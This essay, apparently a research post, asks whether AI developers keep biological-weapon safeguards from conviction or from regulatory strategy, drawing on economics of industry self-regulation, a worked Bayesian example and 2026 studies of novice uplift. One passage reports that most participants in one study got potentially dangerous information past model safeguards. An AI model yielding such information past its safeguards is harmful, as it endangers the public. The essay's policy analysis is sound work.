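Economists studied why companies restrain themselves long before AI companies did so. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models an industry whose customers can campaign for a law against pollution. Campaigning takes time and money, so customers do it only if they would gain enough from the law. Companies can therefore prevent the law by voluntarily cutting pollution, even by less than the law would require, as long as the remaining gain from a law is too small to justify a campaign.

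Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases when the threat increased.

The model explains fairly well why an AI company with no interest in preventing pandemics might still run a classifier. A visible safeguard makes a safety law look less urgent. The model also implies that a company will do less when the threat of regulation falls. But in the model that threat comes from the public, and a change of president doesn't necessarily reduce it. With hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures in early 2025, developers may have thought the threat was growing.

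American drug pricing offers a rare chance to see what companies do after a threat has passed. In 1993 the Clinton administration was preparing a health plan that might have led to price controls. In *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, Ellison and Wolfram (2006) classified drug companies by their vulnerability to price regulation and found that the more vulnerable ones did more to prevent it. According to the abstract, the most notable step was to coordinate on a specific percentage price increase in 1993.

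After the health plan failed in 1994, drug companies did not immediately raise their prices to catch up. Broad measures of drug prices rose at almost the same rate as general inflation from 1993 to 1996, according to The Incidental Economist's *Even the consideration of drug price controls reduces prices*. The industry had limited its price increases for political reasons, and it seems to have kept doing so for about two years after those reasons had gone.

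This makes it harder to treat the persistence of AI safeguards as proof of sincerity, because in December 2026 slightly less than two years had passed since Trump revoked Biden's order. The comparison is loose, since most of the drug companies' restraint was in wholesale prices, and bargaining by insurers may have held prices down for other reasons. Still, a drug company can raise a price much more easily than an AI developer can explain why it has removed a weapons filter, so the drug companies had less reason to wait than AI developers.

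The timing of the first safeguards fits the regulatory-strategy explanation less well. The drug companies acted while the threat of regulation was growing, and so did American hospitals in the 1970s. When the Carter administration proposed caps on hospital payments, hospitals and doctors organised a campaign to slow the growth of hospital expenses in 1978 and 1979, according to the American Hospital Association's *Voluntary Effort*. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections four months after the threat of federal regulation had fallen. A company concerned only about US federal regulation would have had little reason to do that, though one concerned about EU regulation might have.

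Signing a voluntary agreement is even weaker evidence. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examined schemes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these schemes as a way for an industry to pre-empt tougher rules. In Lyon's more general model, they can also be weak tools that a government uses when political opposition has made tougher rules impossible. The September 2026 White House accord looks like this second kind of agreement, since the Senate's talks on a binding law had already stalled when the companies signed it. A company might sign such an agreement without feeling threatened by tougher rules and without being strongly committed to its terms.

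### The chemical industry's experience

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, shows the risk of judging companies by their published policies. The industry's trade association created it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

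In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that it would probably have made anyway.

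Under AI safety frameworks, as under the Responsible Care codes, each company sets its own limits and usually judges for itself whether it has met them. King and Lenox warned that a shared standard can work as a "smoke screen" by making good and bad companies look alike. It can also help a company argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Both are good reasons for a careless company to publish a framework, so a framework alone is weak evidence of motive, and a classifier that blocks real requests is better evidence.

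The study applies less well to the safeguards themselves. King and Lenox measured whether a programme changed its members' behaviour, but a sincere company could have joined Responsible Care and still improved slowly. They also studied an industry with thousands of companies, where a company can easily hide, whereas only a handful of developers make leading AI models. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. That effort involved fewer companies and was backed by the threat of action from a federal regulator. Leading AI developers are also few, but in 2025 no American regulator backed their promises.

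The chemical industry later tightened its programme, and by 2002 it had added compulsory security measures that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives King's later view that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of a law, and often use third parties to check compliance. If that holds for AI, safeguards that rest on conviction alone would be unusual and should be expected to weaken.

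King and Lenox could compare companies because American law required factories to report their toxic releases. Nobody could repeat their study with AI developers, because no developer has to publish how often its classifiers miss a dangerous answer, and most of the published figures come from tests that the developers designed themselves.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much persistence should change someone's mind:

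odds on conviction afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of persistence if conviction is true ÷ chance of persistence if strategy is true)

Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be motivated by conviction or by strategy alone, and that a company with real conviction would have a 0.9 probability of keeping its safeguards. How far the safeguards' persistence should shift that person toward conviction then depends on how likely a purely strategic company would have been to keep them too.

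| Chance that a strategic company keeps its safeguards | Ratio | Probability of conviction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | About 82% |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | About 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

The figure of 0.2 might fit if the federal government were the only source of pressure and had clearly lost interest, while 0.7 might fit if European regulators, state legislatures and courts also gave the company reasons to keep its safeguards. All these inputs are invented, since nobody has measured any of them, and they are useful only for showing which factors matter.

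The results depend mostly on the guess about the strategic company. Lowering the chance for a sincere company from 0.9 to 0.8 barely changes the results, which become 80% and 53%. Raising the chance for a strategic company from 0.2 to 0.7 makes the evidence much weaker.

When the evidence is weak, the conclusion also depends heavily on the starting odds. With a ratio of 1.29, a sceptic would move from 20% to about 24%, and an admirer from 80% to about 84%. Sacks and Anthropic's supporters could therefore agree on every fact about the safeguards and still disagree about the company almost as much as before.

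The seven developers' decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven, because the developers watched one another, hired from the same small group of experts and faced many of the same laws. If they had decided independently, each with a ratio of 1.29, the probability that conviction explains all seven decisions would rise from 50% to about 85%.

### Why a strategic company might have kept them anyway

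I think 0.7 is closer to the truth than 0.2, and it may be too low, because federal pressure fell much less over biological weapons than over AI safety in general. The developers' decision to keep the safeguards is therefore only weak evidence about whether they were responding to that pressure.

Developers also had good reason to expect that the pressure would return. Suppose a classifier costs $5 million a year to run and would cost $50 million to rebuild in a hurry. Running it through a four-year presidency would cost $20 million, so a company that cared only about money would keep it if it saw more than a 40% chance of needing it again. These numbers are invented too, but presidents change often enough for the point to hold. Federal interest in testing new models returned in June 2026, less than eighteen months after the revocation.

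A company spends little to keep a system it has already built, which greatly weakens the evidence about motives from 2026. The evidence from May 2025 is stronger, although Anthropic had done some of the work before the election.

Selection bias also weakens the biological safeguards as evidence of motives, since people ask about them because they survived. Of a dozen commitments, a few would probably survive whatever the companies' motives were, so a fair test has to count the ones that didn't, such as OpenAI's promise to test for persuasion. The commitments that survived mostly let companies keep selling their models, which fits strategy at least as well as conviction.

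### Models improved at the same time

Models became much better at biology just as federal pressure fell, which is the hardest problem to correct for. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Researchers at RAND later found that many biology benchmarks had become too easy to be informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks thought to matter for real risks.

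A company would tighten safeguards as models improve whether it sincerely wanted to prevent harm or strategically wanted to avoid a scandal that would bring regulation, because better models make both harm and scandal more likely. Comparing how fast the safeguards grew with how fast the danger grew would help distinguish these motives, but nobody has a good measure of the danger.

Controlled studies of whether AI models help novices have had mixed results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about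 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, although *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast between digital and physical work. At Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts write attack plans, some with an unreleased model, and found no material uplift in biology.

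The laboratory result already looks dated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for one stage, in which they had to choose DNA fragments and join them. Only 29 people with models had used the right fragments and the right method, and as many as 41% of them succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 requested the right materials and only 12 succeeded, which made poor lab technique look like the problem, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

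Smaller trials can be hard to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 novices planning how to reconstruct a virus, ten with the company's Beam model and ten with a rival, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave material uplift. The trial can't show that because it had no comparison group with only the internet, so two models that helped equally would look the same as two that didn't help.

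This uncertainty makes motives harder to infer. Even a company sincerely concerned about the risk could have read the evidence of 2025 and decided that the danger was still too speculative to justify expensive protections. But no developer is known to have removed its protections after the disappointing laboratory result. Developers may have been sensibly cautious about newer models, or their safeguards may no longer have depended much on evidence.

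Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and Amazon retrained the model, updated its filters and tested again before wider release. OpenAI and Anthropic had both dropped these weapons from their voluntary frameworks. They might defend this by saying that a radiological attack can't spread as a virus can, and that the Amazon study counted plans aimed at as few as 100 casualties. That is a good defense if the companies care about the very worst outcomes, as they say they do.

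In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. Most of them used models without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in May and July 2025. Many leading models had only weak safeguards to drop when Trump took office, so developers' decision to build stronger ones is better evidence of their motives than their decision to keep the existing ones.

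### Motives are probably mixed

A company can act from both conviction and strategy, though the example has so far treated them as alternatives. Innes and Sam (2008) list several motives that earlier economists had proposed for voluntary pollution cuts: deterring campaigns for tighter rules, encouraging rules that raise competitors' costs, avoiding future liability, avoiding boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, adds that cutting pollution might save money. A company can have several of these motives at once and also care about the river.

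People within a company also disagree. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that its own staff debated the size of the biological risk. A researcher may support a classifier because it could help prevent a pandemic, a lawyer because it could help prevent a lawsuit, and a lobbyist because it can be cited to senators. If they all support it for different reasons, the company may not have a single real motive.

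Mixed motives make the persistence of safeguards after deregulation even weaker evidence of why a company keeps them. Suppose that conviction alone, strategy alone and a mixture of both are equally likely at first, and that a company with each motive would keep its safeguards with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95 respectively. Seeing the company keep them then raises the probability that conviction plays some part from 67% to only about 73%.

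Nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 tested whether developers would keep the safeguards out of conviction alone, because European rules, possible lawsuits and nervous customers gave them other reasons to do so throughout that period.

### What would separate the explanations

Developers' motives would be much easier to test if Congress overrode the state laws, shielded developers from lawsuits and asked for nothing in return. European rules would remain, but a strategic company would have much less reason to keep its classifiers, so keeping them would be much stronger evidence about its motives than it is now. This scenario isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI asked for something close to it in March 2025.

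Another test could come if a rival released a High-capability model without comparable safeguards and took a large share of the market. OpenAI would then have a motive to relax its own safeguards, and an excuse under its own framework. If it kept full protections while losing customers, that would be strong evidence that it believed in them, particularly if regulators had not punished the rival.

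Researchers could also compare developers by how exposed they are to regulation, as Ellison and Wolfram did with drug companies. If strategy explains the safeguards, companies with large European sales should have stronger safeguards than companies with equally capable models but without large European sales, and should strengthen them in the months before a rule takes effect. If conviction explains them, safeguards should depend on the results of capability tests, regardless of where the company sells. The comparison would be difficult because there are few companies, and they differ in so many other ways that one or two unusual ones could decide the result.

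Protections that outsiders cannot see would be especially good evidence of a company's motives, because a company acting for show has little reason to spend money on controls over a model it uses only internally, or on searching for failures it could have ignored. Anthropic published cases in which its classifiers had largely failed to block worrying research. This is mild evidence of the same kind, although publishing them also helped the company argue for its trusted-access programmes.

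The best evidence of motives would be internal records from the first half of 2025, which a lawsuit or whistleblower might reveal. They could show whether staff argued for the protections by citing test results or the date of the European Code, what they expected the protections to cost, and whether anyone proposed dropping them after Trump revoked Biden's order. If executives rejected such a proposal on safety grounds while expecting it to stay private, that would be stronger evidence than their companies' public statements.
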